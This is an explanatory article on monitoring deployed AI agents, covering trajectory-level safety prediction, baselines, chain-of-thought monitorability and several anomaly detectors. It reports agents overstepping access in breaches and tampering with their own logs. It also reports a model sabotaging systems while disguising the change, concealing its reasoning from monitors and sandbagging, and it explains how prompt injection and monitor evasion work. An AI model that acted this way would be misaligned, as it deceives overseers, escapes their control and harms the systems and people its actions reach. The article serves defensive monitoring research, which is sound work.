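# Detecting abnormal behaviour and predicting unsafe trajectories in deployed AI agents

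## What a monitor of an AI agent is asked to do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and reading their results. Most of the actions are tool calls: requests to another program to open a file, run some code, search a database or send an email. A surrounding program, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness, gives the model its inputs, manages its tool calls and returns the results. A monitor is a separate program that watches the agent while it works, and raises an alarm or steps in when the agent's behaviour looks wrong or seems likely to lead to harm. The harness is a natural place to attach a monitor because the tool calls pass through it.

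Monitoring an AI agent means watching it while it acts, when it may still be possible to prevent harm. This became pressing in 2026, because agents now take far more actions than people can read, and some of those actions have reached systems that nobody meant them to touch. The best-known cases are the July breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing, and the unauthorised access to Australian and US government websites that OpenAI has disclosed since September 23. Investigating such incidents afterwards can be expensive. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to go through 50 petabytes of data and establish how far its agents had gone.

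### One run, three steps

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise recent customer feedback and share it. The agent reads a confidential customer file, writes a summary that includes some of the customers' personal details, and leaks those details by emailing the summary outside the company. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) opens with nearly the same example.

A step is an action together with its result, so the agent takes three steps. A run is one complete execution of the agent on one task. The trajectory is the sequence of steps in the run, written (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃), where a is an action and o is what the agent observed in return. A prefix is the part of the trajectory that has happened so far. After the agent has written the summary, the prefix has two steps, and the run may or may not end in a leak.

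A trace is the stored record of a trajectory, and it may be incomplete. A log that keeps the tool names but omits the text of the email contains all three steps without showing whether personal details left the company. The field uses these terms loosely (Anthropic uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably for the complete record of an attempt), but the difference matters because a monitor has only the trace to work from. A monitor also cannot rely on the agent's own account of events. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) points to models that write a refusal while still making the forbidden tool call.

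### Why a check on each step passes all three

The simplest safeguard checks one action at a time and returns "safe" or "unsafe". Reading the file passes because the task calls for customer feedback and the agent has permission to open it. Writing a summary passes because it is ordinary office work. Sending an email passes because the company gave the agent an email tool. Dhodapkar and Pishori formally describe this as a case where safe(aₜ | contextₜ) is true at every step t but the sequence as a whole breaks a safety requirement. The email in step 3 is harmful because of a fact about step 1, and the check no longer has that fact when it judges the email.

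Someone who wants a harmful result can also deliberately divide it into requests that each look plausible, a problem that *Reassembling Distributed Risk* addresses. Benchmarks are starting to cover risks that emerge only across steps. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists two, TraceSafe and ATBench, that score complete tool-calling trajectories.

How well a step-by-step check works depends on what information it has. A check that reads the email and finds account numbers in it might well stop step 3 on its own. Dhodapkar and Pishori write that per-step evaluation "fundamentally cannot" detect such cases, which is a stronger claim than their results support. They collected runs of an agent in a simulated office and kept 72 for testing, 38 with a violation and 34 without. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones raised an alarm on 20 of the 38 runs with a violation.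 It also raised one on 13 of the 34 safe runs, so an alarm was only weak evidence of a violation. When the model was also given the three most recent actions, it caught 22 violations and wrongly flagged 16 safe runs. The added context made it flag more runs of both kinds without making it much better at telling them apart.

These counts may be inaccurate because most of the labels came from rules about which tools the agent had used and how sensitive its files were, and the emails' contents were not checked. A judge that correctly passed a cleaned-up summary could have been recorded as missing a leak.

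### Detecting, predicting and enforcing

People use the word "monitor" for programs that do three quite different jobs.

One task is to detect deviations, which are differences between what the agent does and what its operators expected. The monitor compares the trajectory with a baseline, which is a description of expected behaviour. If the company's agent has sent two hundred summaries, all to colleagues, then the outside address at step 3 stands out. A detector can establish only that the behaviour is unusual, and unusual behaviour may be harmless.

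Another task is to predict violations. A violation is an event that breaks a stated safety requirement, here that customer data must not leave the company. The monitor takes the prefix and estimates how likely a violation is within some horizon, say the next five steps. After step 1 nothing has gone wrong, but the agent holds confidential data and has an email tool. If many past runs with that beginning ended in a leak, the estimate should already be high. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use P[ψ | π], the probability that the safety requirement ψ will continue to hold given the partial trace π. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. It puts water on to boil, then goes to fetch a parcel. At minute four it has broken no rule, so a monitor that only detects breaches has nothing to report. A predictive monitor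 tracks the stove, the robot's location and the time elapsed, and can send the robot back before the ten minutes are up.

The third job is to enforce rules about which actions an agent may take. A rule might forbid an agent that has read a confidential file from emailing an outside address. A program checks every proposed action against the rule before the action takes effect, and in the example it blocks step 3. This differs from the step-by-step check described earlier because the rule refers to the past, so the program has to remember whether the agent has read such a file. Taleb and colleagues (2023) distinguish enforcement from verification by whether the monitor intervenes. An enforcement monitor must supply a proper alternative to a trace that breaks the rule, while a verification monitor only reports the violation.

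Each job needs different information. A detector needs records of ordinary runs. A predictor also needs records of how past runs ended, which requires a definition of the violation. Enforcement needs no past runs, but it does need a precise rule and the facts that the rule mentions, so someone must already have classified the customer file as confidential.

Actual systems often mix the jobs. To act on a predicted probability, someone has to choose a threshold and a response, and Dhodapkar and Pishori deliberately keep that policy separate from the prediction. Their options include blocking the action, inserting a warning into the agent's context, pausing for human approval and suggesting a safer alternative. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, would go further and keep enforcement strictly formal. Learned predictions would only give earlier notice, with ordinary checking as the fallback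 when the predictions prove unreliable. This is a design proposal in a vision paper, with no experiment to support it.

### Where the ideas come from

Detection comes from computer security. The textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective* starts its timeline in 1980, when James Anderson proposed using audit records to identify misuse of computers. Dorothy Denning then introduced the field's premise that break-ins involve abnormal use of a system. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji found that short sequences of the requests a program makes to its operating system distinguish normal from abnormal running. An agent's tool calls are fairly similar to these requests. Enforcement and part of the work on prediction come from runtime verification, a branch of software engineering that checks a program's current execution against a stated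 property. In its simplest form, as Leucker describes it, the monitor outputs yes or no. Bartocci and colleagues note in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that the field is also called runtime monitoring, trace analysis and dynamic analysis, which are useful search terms. In *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, Falcone and colleagues credit Fred Schneider's security automata with the step from reporting violations to preventing them.

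### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

Denning's premise was that attacks are abnormal. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) argued that much of the research had also assumed the converse, that abnormal activity is probably an attack, without defending it. They argued that neither assumption holds on modern networks, where many malicious events look normal and many odd ones are harmless. Both kinds of event also occur with AI agents.

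Take an agent that normally opens one customer file per task and today opens forty, because a manager has asked for the yearly report. A detector will flag the run and there is nothing wrong with it. A recorded case comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.5 was taking a test about booking a flight and discovered a loophole in the booking policy. It failed the test as written and, in Anthropic's view, found the user a better solution. (An airline might have taken a different view of the loophole.)

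Suppose an agent has emailed raw customer records to an outside contractor every Friday since the company installed it. A baseline learned from those Fridays includes the leak, so the detector will raise its first alarm in the week the leak stops. The same problem could arise with the runs in Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiment, where all 100 runs of the research and communication tasks were labelled as ending in a violation. Some of those emails may have been properly cleaned, for the reason given above, but a detector that used these runs as its baseline would treat sending out sensitive data as routine.

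In both cases, harm depends on what the system's owner allows. Gates and Taylor give the example of peer-to-peer services, which a military site may treat as malicious and a university as normal traffic. Similarly, emailing customer data to an outside law firm could be a breach at one company and a contractual duty at another. Data about usual behaviour cannot show whether the email is a breach, so someone has to write the requirement down. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express in a comment on the recent incidents that a monitor is only as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations deploy agents without specifying one.

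### Counting how well a monitor does

Imagine ten runs of the company's agent, with a monitor switched on that can raise an alarm at any step.

| Run | What the agent did | Violation at step | First alarm at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emailed a summary to a colleague | none | none |
| 2 | Read the confidential customer file, wrote a summary, emailed it outside | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Opened forty files for the yearly report | none | 5 |
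| 4 | Posted a summary on the internal website | none | none |
| 5 | Copied customer records to a public folder | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | Emailed a public brochure outside | none | none |
| 7 | Sent the contractor the usual Friday records | 4 | none |
| 8 | Answered a question without opening a file | none | none |
| 9 | Emailed a confidential summary to the company's law firm, with permission | none | 3 |
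| 10 | Uploaded the customer file to an outside translation site | 6 | 6 |

Four of the ten runs are unsafe (2, 5, 7 and 10), so the base rate, the share of all runs that are unsafe, is 40%. The detection rate is the share of unsafe runs on which the monitor raises an alarm. It raises one on three of the four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs on which the monitor raises an alarm. It raises one on two of the six (3 and 9), or 33%. Precision is the share of alarms that are on unsafe runs, which is three of five, or 60%.

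Lead time is the number of steps or amount of time between the first alarm and the violation. It is one step in run 2, five in run 5 and none in run 10, an average of two. All three runs count equally towards the detection rate, even though the alarm in run 10 sounded as the file was leaving. The lead time needed depends on who or what has to react. One step is enough for a program that can block the next action automatically, but it is of little use to a person who must first open and read the trace.

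Published false-alarm rates also need a unit. Gates and Taylor criticise one intrusion detector's reported rates of 4% and 14% because a reader cannot tell whether they are percentages of packets or of whole sessions. The unit makes a large difference for agents, since a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of safe steps will flag nearly 8% of safe eight-step runs if its errors are independent.

On 72 test runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori's predictive monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%), with an average lead time of 3.7 steps. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 90%. But more than half of those runs were unsafe, and a company would hope for a much lower share among its own. Precision falls as unsafe runs become rarer. If the four unsafe runs from the table were mixed with 996 safe ones, and the table's detection and false-alarm rates stayed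 the same, the monitor would still catch three but would also raise 332 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. For this reason, Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector more than the detection rate does.

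## Recording what the agent does and defining what is expected

Before choosing a detection method, the builder of a monitor has to decide where to observe the agent and what to compare its behaviour with. The number of false alarms depends heavily on both choices.

One event illustrates both choices. Suppose an employee of a software company asks a coding agent to correct a misspelt heading on the company's invoices. Partway through the run, the agent opens a repository (a store of program code) called payroll, which it has never opened before.

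### Where to observe

A network gateway is a program that relays the agent's requests to other services. It can record when the agent asked for the payroll repository, what it requested and how much data came back. It cannot record what the agent then does with the files on its own machine, or why the agent wanted them. The gateway's log is hard for the agent to edit because it sits on a separate machine, but traffic can bypass the gateway. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which researchers told the model Astra to do a normal coding job while secretly sabotaging a replica of OpenAI's own systems. In one run, Astra redirected a request to a server that nobody was monitoring and presented the change as a small, permitted test. Even a monitor that could read the whole run failed to flag it, although such failures were rare.

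The harness can keep a fuller record, including the employee's request, everything the model read, each tool call and its result, and any other agents the agent started. It doesn't record what happens inside a tool, so if the agent runs a script, the harness logs the command and the printed output but not which files the script read or changed. This record is also easier to tamper with, because the harness often runs on the same machine as the agent's code. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach found that roughly one in five of the agents involved had tried to alter their own activity records, according to The Indian Express. The log therefore needs to be stored somewhere the agent cannot write.

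Inspecting the systems that the agent acts on shows what has changed, regardless of what the agent reports. OpenAI used this method to decide whether Astra's sabotage had succeeded. But opening payroll changes nothing in the repository, so comparing its contents before and after would not detect it. The comparison would also miss most leaks, because they consist of reading and sending data. When people and agents share an account, it may also be unclear who made a change. An agent with administrator rights could restore a file or delete an access log before anyone inspects the system.

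### Written reasoning as a signal

Many models plan their next step in a written chain of thought before they act. In the payroll case, this text might contain the only stated reason for opening the repository, for instance that the invoice template takes its headings from a file there. It can also be the only evidence of intent, as when a model deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging) and its wrong answers look just like honest mistakes. However, the monitored model writes the chain of thought itself and can leave things out.

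OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported in December 2025 that reading a model's chain of thought could work far better than watching its actions and outputs alone, though researchers worried that this advantage might not last if training changed. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. But its *Safety overview*, published on September 3, 2026, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

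OpenAI tested how well its models can control their reasoning by giving them exam questions with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words or to alternate capital and small letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one case, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and still answered correctly.

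OpenAI also had a second model judge what Astra had done from its reasoning alone, from its actions alone, or from everything. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its reasoning but easier to monitor from its actions. Most of the decline in monitoring from reasoning came from shorter or empty chains of thought. Part of the improvement in monitoring from actions is an artifact of the scoring. On one task, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra scored as easier to monitor because it hid them less skilfully. Overall, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions.

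Astra's reasoning was less useful for monitoring when Astra was told about the monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. After the researchers added a sentence telling Astra that such a monitor was present, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them. Sandbagging is harder to catch because there is no incriminating action. When the researchers told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test and avoid detection, the reasoning monitor identified under 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

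In most of these tests, the researchers had instructed the model to misbehave or to hide its misbehaviour, so the results are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. Astra also seems limited in what it can hide. When it had to solve maths problems that need long written working while pretending to do something else, a monitor with a full view detected this every time. But Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and it could evade a monitor on tasks it can do this way.

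*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The study used two measures that it called imperfect stand-ins for monitorability: how much models can do without written reasoning, and how much control they have over that reasoning. Models that predict text better in their initial training can do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase their control over it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on December 2, 2026, reported that several properties on which monitoring relies were weakening in the institute's tests of unreleased models.

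Reading an agent's written reasoning can even make a monitor miss more violations. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) reported on a simulation by AISI in which a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The later model missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor got worse, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Plausible excuses in the reasoning, like the "permitted test" in the sabotage run, may explain the result. A cautious builder could raise an alarm when the reasoning contains an admission, but not let an innocent explanation cancel an alarm that the actions have already raised.

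### Which input led to which action

Two runs can contain the same tool calls in the same order but differ in why the agent made them. For example, an agent might read a bug report, open an invoice template and then open payroll. It could open payroll because the template refers to a file there, or because a stranger told it to in a comment on the bug report, which security researchers call prompt injection. A monitor that records only the sequence of tool calls cannot distinguish the two cases.

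Provenance is the record of which input led to which action. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), represents it as a graph. The nodes are pieces of information, such as a request, a document or a tool's output, and events, such as a tool call or a read from memory. The edges have types that distinguish influence from support. For example, a false note in the agent's memory that invoice headings are in the payroll repository may cause the agent to open that repository, but it doesn't justify doing so.

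*AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) notes that ordinary logs can show which request failed but often cannot show which earlier event caused the failure.

The harness can easily record some of these links, such as that an email contains a passage copied from a file, or that the stranger's comment was in the model's context when it chose its next action. It cannot directly observe whether the model acted on the comment. If it treats everything in the context as an influence, then after forty documents nearly every action appears to depend on nearly every source, and the monitor will flag far too many actions. Someone could rerun the task without the comment to see whether the agent still opens payroll, but that requires another run, and the model may behave differently even if the comment had no effect.

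Such records are also less trustworthy when they are poorly protected against editing. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of traces that would reveal tampering. No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance. They found the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they may have missed some.

### Four baselines and one repository

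Whether the agent should have opened the repository depends on the baseline for expected behaviour, so even a perfect record of the payroll event would not settle it. Four kinds of baseline are common. Suppose the company has the following information.

| Baseline | What the company knows | Verdict on opening payroll |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own past | In 300 runs it has never opened payroll | Unusual |
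| Similar agents | The company's other coding agents open payroll every week | Normal |
| The task as assigned | Correct a misspelt heading on the invoices | Apparently unnecessary |
| The declared role and permissions | Coding agents may read every repository | Allowed |

These verdicts are all correct because each uses a different standard. If the employee had instead asked why overtime was missing from the invoices of hourly staff, the agent would have had a good reason to look in payroll, but the event would still have been unusual compared with the agent's own past. If the company had limited its coding agents to the billing repositories, the action would have been forbidden even if other agents often did the same thing.

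An agent's past behaviour is easy to record and use as a baseline without anyone having to write down what is expected, but every new kind of job will look suspicious. Comparing the agent with others removes some of those alarms if they do similar work, but it fails when they all go wrong together. In the Hugging Face breach, roughly 700 agents ended up cooperating, and Monash researcher Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that none of them looked suspicious individually. Comparing them with each other would probably have made the breach look normal.

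The assigned task is the baseline closest to what the employee wanted, but it is also the hardest to apply, because something, usually another language model, has to judge whether opening payroll helps to correct a heading. Arora gives the example of an OpenAI agent assigned to summarise public data on medical spending. It was refused access to an Australian Medicare website by one route and tried another. He argues that a refusal followed by a new attempt should count as a warning sign. A baseline learned from the agent's past might treat it as normal persistence.

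Clear instructions can also change what the agent does. OpenAI reports that in simulated cybersecurity exercises that AISI ran, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 after AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. The clearer boundary also gives a monitor a definite rule to check.

Permissions are the most definite standard for judging an agent's actions, but they tend to be too broad. Companies often grant an agent access for one job and leave it in place afterwards. Arora warns that an agent's access can grow in this way without anyone reconsidering whether it still suits the original task. A monitor that checks only permissions would then raise fewer alarms as the agent became able to do more damage.

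### A proposed format for agent records

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for recording agents' actions and comparing them with baselines. Sharif adapts it from tools that companies already use to spot odd behaviour in employees' accounts. Like Pei's proposal, AEBA is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards. It has no standing as a standard, and the rules for such drafts allow people to cite it only as work in progress. The task force's page for the first version, from April 2026, lists no intended status and no stream, the route by which a draft becomes an official publication. The revision of August 26 expires in February 2027.

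In AEBA, each event contains the agent's identity, the machine it ran on, the time, a sequence number and the details of the action. It also contains a hash of the agent's previous event, a short fingerprint computed from that event's contents. If someone later edits or removes an event, the hash stored in the next event no longer matches. A cryptographic signature establishes who issued the event. These measures reveal later tampering but don't ensure that the original entry is true. The draft allows agents to sign their own events, so an agent could sign a false account. The chain of hashes preserves only the order of events, and no mandatory field links an action to the input that led to it.

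A program then gives each event a deviation score between 0 and 1. The score combines how fast the agent is acting, what mix of actions it takes, how likely its choice of tool was and how well the event fits the behaviour of similar agents. Whoever builds the system chooses the weights. The minimum baseline does not include which repositories an agent opens. Opening the payroll repository uses the same tool as opening any other, so the score might barely change unless the company added a field for repositories. The score also does not include the agent's assigned task.

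Sharif illustrates the method with an invented shopping agent that normally makes payments of about $40. An attacker's prompt causes it to attempt fifteen payments of $5,000 in thirty seconds, to a new recipient and through an unusual payment service. The speed, the recipient, the service and the sudden concentration on payments all count towards an alarm but, surprisingly, the amount does not. A single $5,000 payment would be harder to detect because it would lack the signal from speed and much of the signal from the mix of actions. The draft contains no measurements of how often the method would catch either case.

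### When the baseline is wrong

A baseline built from too few runs makes ordinary work look abnormal. Suppose an agent's legitimate work includes thirty uncommon actions, each of which occurs independently in one run out of fifty. After 20 recorded runs, about twenty of the thirty will not have appeared. A monitor that flags anything new would then raise an alarm on about a third of ordinary runs, compared with about 1% after 200 recorded runs. A new agent can use a baseline from similar agents until it has enough runs of its own, and Sharif proposes letting an agent keep its history when it moves to another system.

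More data doesn't help if the history already contains unsafe behaviour, like the Friday emails to the contractor in the previous section. An attacker can also create such a history by changing an agent's behaviour in steps too small to raise an alarm. Sharif proposes keeping one baseline for the last 24 hours and another for about 90 days, and raising an alarm when they diverge. This could catch a change that takes a week. But a habit that has lasted longer than 90 days will be in both baselines, and Sharif accepts that AEBA cannot detect harmful behaviour that has always been within the baseline. Someone therefore has to check the recorded runs against a written requirement before the monitor learns from them.

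The opposite mistake is to treat an intended update as drift (a gradual change in behaviour across many steps or runs). If a company replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra, a monitor that tracked the length of written reasoning would probably raise alarms at once, even if nothing had gone wrong, because Astra writes much less at the same setting. AEBA requires a signed event whenever someone changes the agent's code, its model or the software it depends on, so that a monitor can distinguish announced changes from unexplained ones.

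The signature shows only that someone with the right key announced the change. The new version may still be less safe, or may include a component that an attacker has altered. If the monitor accepts the new behaviour as normal, it will accept any new fault as normal too. A safer approach is to run both versions on the same tasks and examine the differences before starting a new baseline. OpenAI reported a similar comparison between Astra and Sol, using a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra also reveals less in its reasoning, so some of that drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor no longer noticed.

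## Detecting an abnormal run

A detector takes the trace of one run, measures how far it departs from the baseline and raises an alarm if the departure passes a threshold. Designs differ mainly in what counts as a departure. One of the simplest, now thirty years old, counts pairs of actions that are absent from the baseline.

### Counting unfamiliar sequences

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes a detector for abnormal runs of ordinary programs such as sendmail, which delivers email. The detector used only the names of the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and their order. For each call, it stored which calls had followed it one place later, two places later and so on, up to a fixed distance. It judged a new run by counting the pairs of calls, at these distances, that it had not stored.

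The same method works on tool calls. Suppose the software company's coding agent has completed one normal run: search, open, edit, test, open, edit, test, commit. (To commit is to save the finished change.) Looking two places ahead gives this store:

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| search | open | edit |
| open | edit | test |
| edit | test | open, commit |
| test | open, commit | edit |
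| commit | nothing | nothing |

On a later run, the agent calls search, open, edit and commit, in that order. Every tool is familiar, but two of the run's five pairs are new. Commit has never directly followed edit, and it has never come two places after open. The run therefore scores 2/5, or 40%, and the two new pairs show that the agent saved its change without testing it. In general, a run of L calls with a lookahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs.

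The same abnormality gets a lower score in a longer run. If a run of 200 calls ended with the same untested change and was otherwise familiar, two of its 397 pairs would be new, or 0.5%. One of the real attacks on sendmail disturbed only 0.3% of pairs. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji changed the measure in 1998. They stored whole sequences of ten calls, compared each new sequence with the most similar stored one and counted the positions where the two differed. A run's score was the largest difference in it, so a strange passage counted as much in a long run as in a short one.

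Forrest and colleagues learned sendmail's normal behaviour by sending 112 varied test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. The store held only about 1,500 pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. In successful attacks on sendmail, 0.3% to 4.2% of pairs were unfamiliar at the same window size. Normal messages produced no unfamiliar pairs, but the researchers had added every mismatch to the store while building it, so this result can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate.

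The method also ignores what each call contains, so opening payroll looks the same as opening any other repository. AEBA's minimum baseline has the same limitation. The company could store "open payroll" and "open billing" as different calls, but then every new file or repository would look unfamiliar.

Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because most programs have fixed code that makes system calls at fixed places. An AI agent chooses each call as it goes, so two good runs on the same task may look quite different. Newer detectors are therefore designed to ignore unimportant differences in the order of calls and to account for what the calls mean.

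### TraceAegis: learning the order and content of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a profile of normal behaviour from a gateway's logs of ordinary runs. The logs record each tool call's input, output and position in the sequence. The detector doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of recognised symptoms, uses a triage tool to find suitable departments, and gets a checklist from each one.

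TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels. An agent helping a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might fetch the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists in either order. Both orders occur in ordinary runs, so the algorithm puts all the department tools on one level, below the symptom list and the triage tool. It then splits the run into a short path for each department, so that the order of the departments no longer matters. One path goes from the symptom list through triage to orthopaedics, and the other goes through the same two tools to psychiatry.

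A language model then turns each path into a rule. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain led there in another, the merged rule is that either symptom can lead to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if any of its paths has never occurred before. If all the paths are familiar, a language model checks whether their contents satisfy the rules. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

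Most published scores for such detectors are F1 scores. F1 combines precision P and detection rate R (called recall in machine-learning papers) as 2PR/(P + R), and it is near 1 only when both are high. The monitor in the earlier table of ten runs had a precision of 0.60 and a detection rate of 0.75, so its F1 was 0.67. F1 depends on the base rate because precision does, and about half the runs in the published tests were abnormal.

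With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis had an F1 of 0.965 on the clinic agent and 0.932 on an agent that handles a company's purchase requests. (The paper's introduction appears to swap the two figures.) DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.850 and 0.842 without TraceAegis. The published figures imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 ordinary clinic runs and 21 of 300 ordinary purchasing runs.

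The levels contributed more than the rules. The clinic score fell to 0.756 when Liu and colleagues removed the levels, and to 0.908 when they removed the rules. The choice of language model also matters a lot. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis caught all 150 purchasing runs with an unfamiliar order, but only 64 of the 150 with a familiar order but wrong contents. The paper presents TraceAegis as a way to analyse runs after they finish and gives no timings.

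### Trajectory Guard: comparing the run with the task

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) wanted a detector fast enough to run alongside the agent, and first tried two approaches that failed. Both used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The first averaged the embeddings of all steps in a run and looked for averages unlike those of ordinary runs. Advani tried three standard outlier detectors on these averages, and none had an F1 above 0.69.

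Averaging hides a bad step for the same reason the percentage did in the 200-call run. Suppose one step in a ten-step run has an embedding at a distance of 1 from that of a proper step. The run's average moves by only 0.1. If the averages of ordinary runs typically differ by 0.3 because the tasks differ, the bad run won't stand out. Averaging also discards the order of the steps, so checking an email address before sending the email gives the same average as checking it afterwards.

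Advani next trained an embedding model to place each task close to its own trajectory and far from the trajectories of other tasks, which raised F1 to about 0.82. The model could detect when a trajectory suited a different task, but it still ignored the order of steps and did not transfer well between trajectories written in different formats.

The final design keeps the comparison with the task and adds a small recurrent network, a type of model that reads a sequence one item at a time. The network compresses the steps into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the original sequence from them. If it has learned from well-formed sequences, it should reconstruct those accurately and strange ones badly. Training minimises

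L = L_task + 0.5 × L_reconstruction.

The first term penalises the model unless a task is at least 1 closer to its own trajectory than to another task's. The second is the mean squared difference between the original sequence and its reconstruction.

Advani trained the model only on good trajectories, 5,752 in total. To choose the alarm threshold and run the main test, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other good trajectories. In one example, an agent changing a customer's phone services starts searching for new applications to download. On these altered trajectories and 1,000 good ones, the detector had an F1 of 0.92. On the set used for tuning, the task comparison alone scored 0.82 and reconstruction alone scored 0.75.

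Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds to check a trajectory on a graphics processor. Advani also asked language models to judge the same trajectories over the internet, and they took between 557 and 735 milliseconds. One of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was slightly more accurate than Trajectory Guard, with an F1 of 0.95. On an ordinary processor, Trajectory Guard took 161 milliseconds, only about three and a half times faster than the fastest language model.

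Trajectory Guard is weaker on long runs because it has to fit every run, whatever its length, into 128 numbers. Its F1 was 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps and 0.87 on those of eleven or more. Many useful agents take hundreds of steps. The detector also receives only the agent's actions, not their results, so it cannot detect a malicious instruction in a web page until the agent acts on it.

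### TrajAD: finding the faulty step

An alarm on a long run is more useful if it also identifies where the run went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read the task and the agent's reasoning, actions and results so far, then output a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. The check repeats at a fixed interval of steps. After an alarm, the system stops the agent, restores the state from before the faulty step and lets it try again. Restoring the state could work well for file edits, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

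Training such a model requires many runs whose faults are known. To make them, Liu and colleagues took 34,436 good trajectories from an existing collection covering mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and embodied tasks (acting in a physical environment). They altered one step in each and had a strong language model write the rest of the run as if the agent had continued after the error. Because they had chosen the step to alter, they knew which step was faulty without anyone having to label it.

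The faults include wrong reasoning or tool calls, wasted steps such as cleaning the same object twice, and carrying on when a task is impossible or already finished. Wasted steps are deviations, but most would not break a safety requirement, so TrajAD's scores reflect faulty work in general and only partly harm. The resulting dataset, TrajBench, pairs 31,742 faulty trajectories with their originals. Human reviewers of 500 samples agreed with the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

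Training raised the macro-F1 of Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run cheaply, from 70.4% to 81.8% on the tenth of TrajBench kept for testing. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two detectors' scores. A larger model, with eight billion parameters, reached 79.0% after the same training.

Finding the faulty step was harder. TrajAD succeeded 53.8% of the time, up from 5.5% before training. Success required naming the exact step and giving a description that roughly matched its content. The description was needed because models often guessed the right step number without identifying the fault. A system that used TrajAD to choose where to restart would often restart in the wrong place, and if that was after the real fault, the fault would remain. Liu and colleagues report no timings.

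### How far the scores carry over to real failures

The scores above come mostly from failures that researchers made for the purpose.

| Detector | Abnormal runs in the test | Reported recall | Normal runs in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | 300 constructed clinic runs | 96% | about 300 |
| TraceAegis | 300 constructed purchasing runs | 93% | about 300 |
| TraceAegis | 140 attacks by a company's own testers | 94% | not reported |
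| Trajectory Guard | 836 trajectories altered by GPT-5 | 91% | 1,000 |
| Trajectory Guard | 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark | 86% | none |
| Trajectory Guard | 184 failure logs from Who&When | 92% | none |
| TrajAD | about 3,200 altered trajectories | 82% | about 3,200 |

None of these tests combines failures that arose on their own with normal runs of the same agents. The Who&When logs, which come from multi-agent systems, are the closest to real failures. But they include no normal runs, so a program that flagged every run would score 100% on them. Two of the language models that Advani used for comparison did score 100%, which doesn't show whether they detect failures accurately or would also flag many normal runs.

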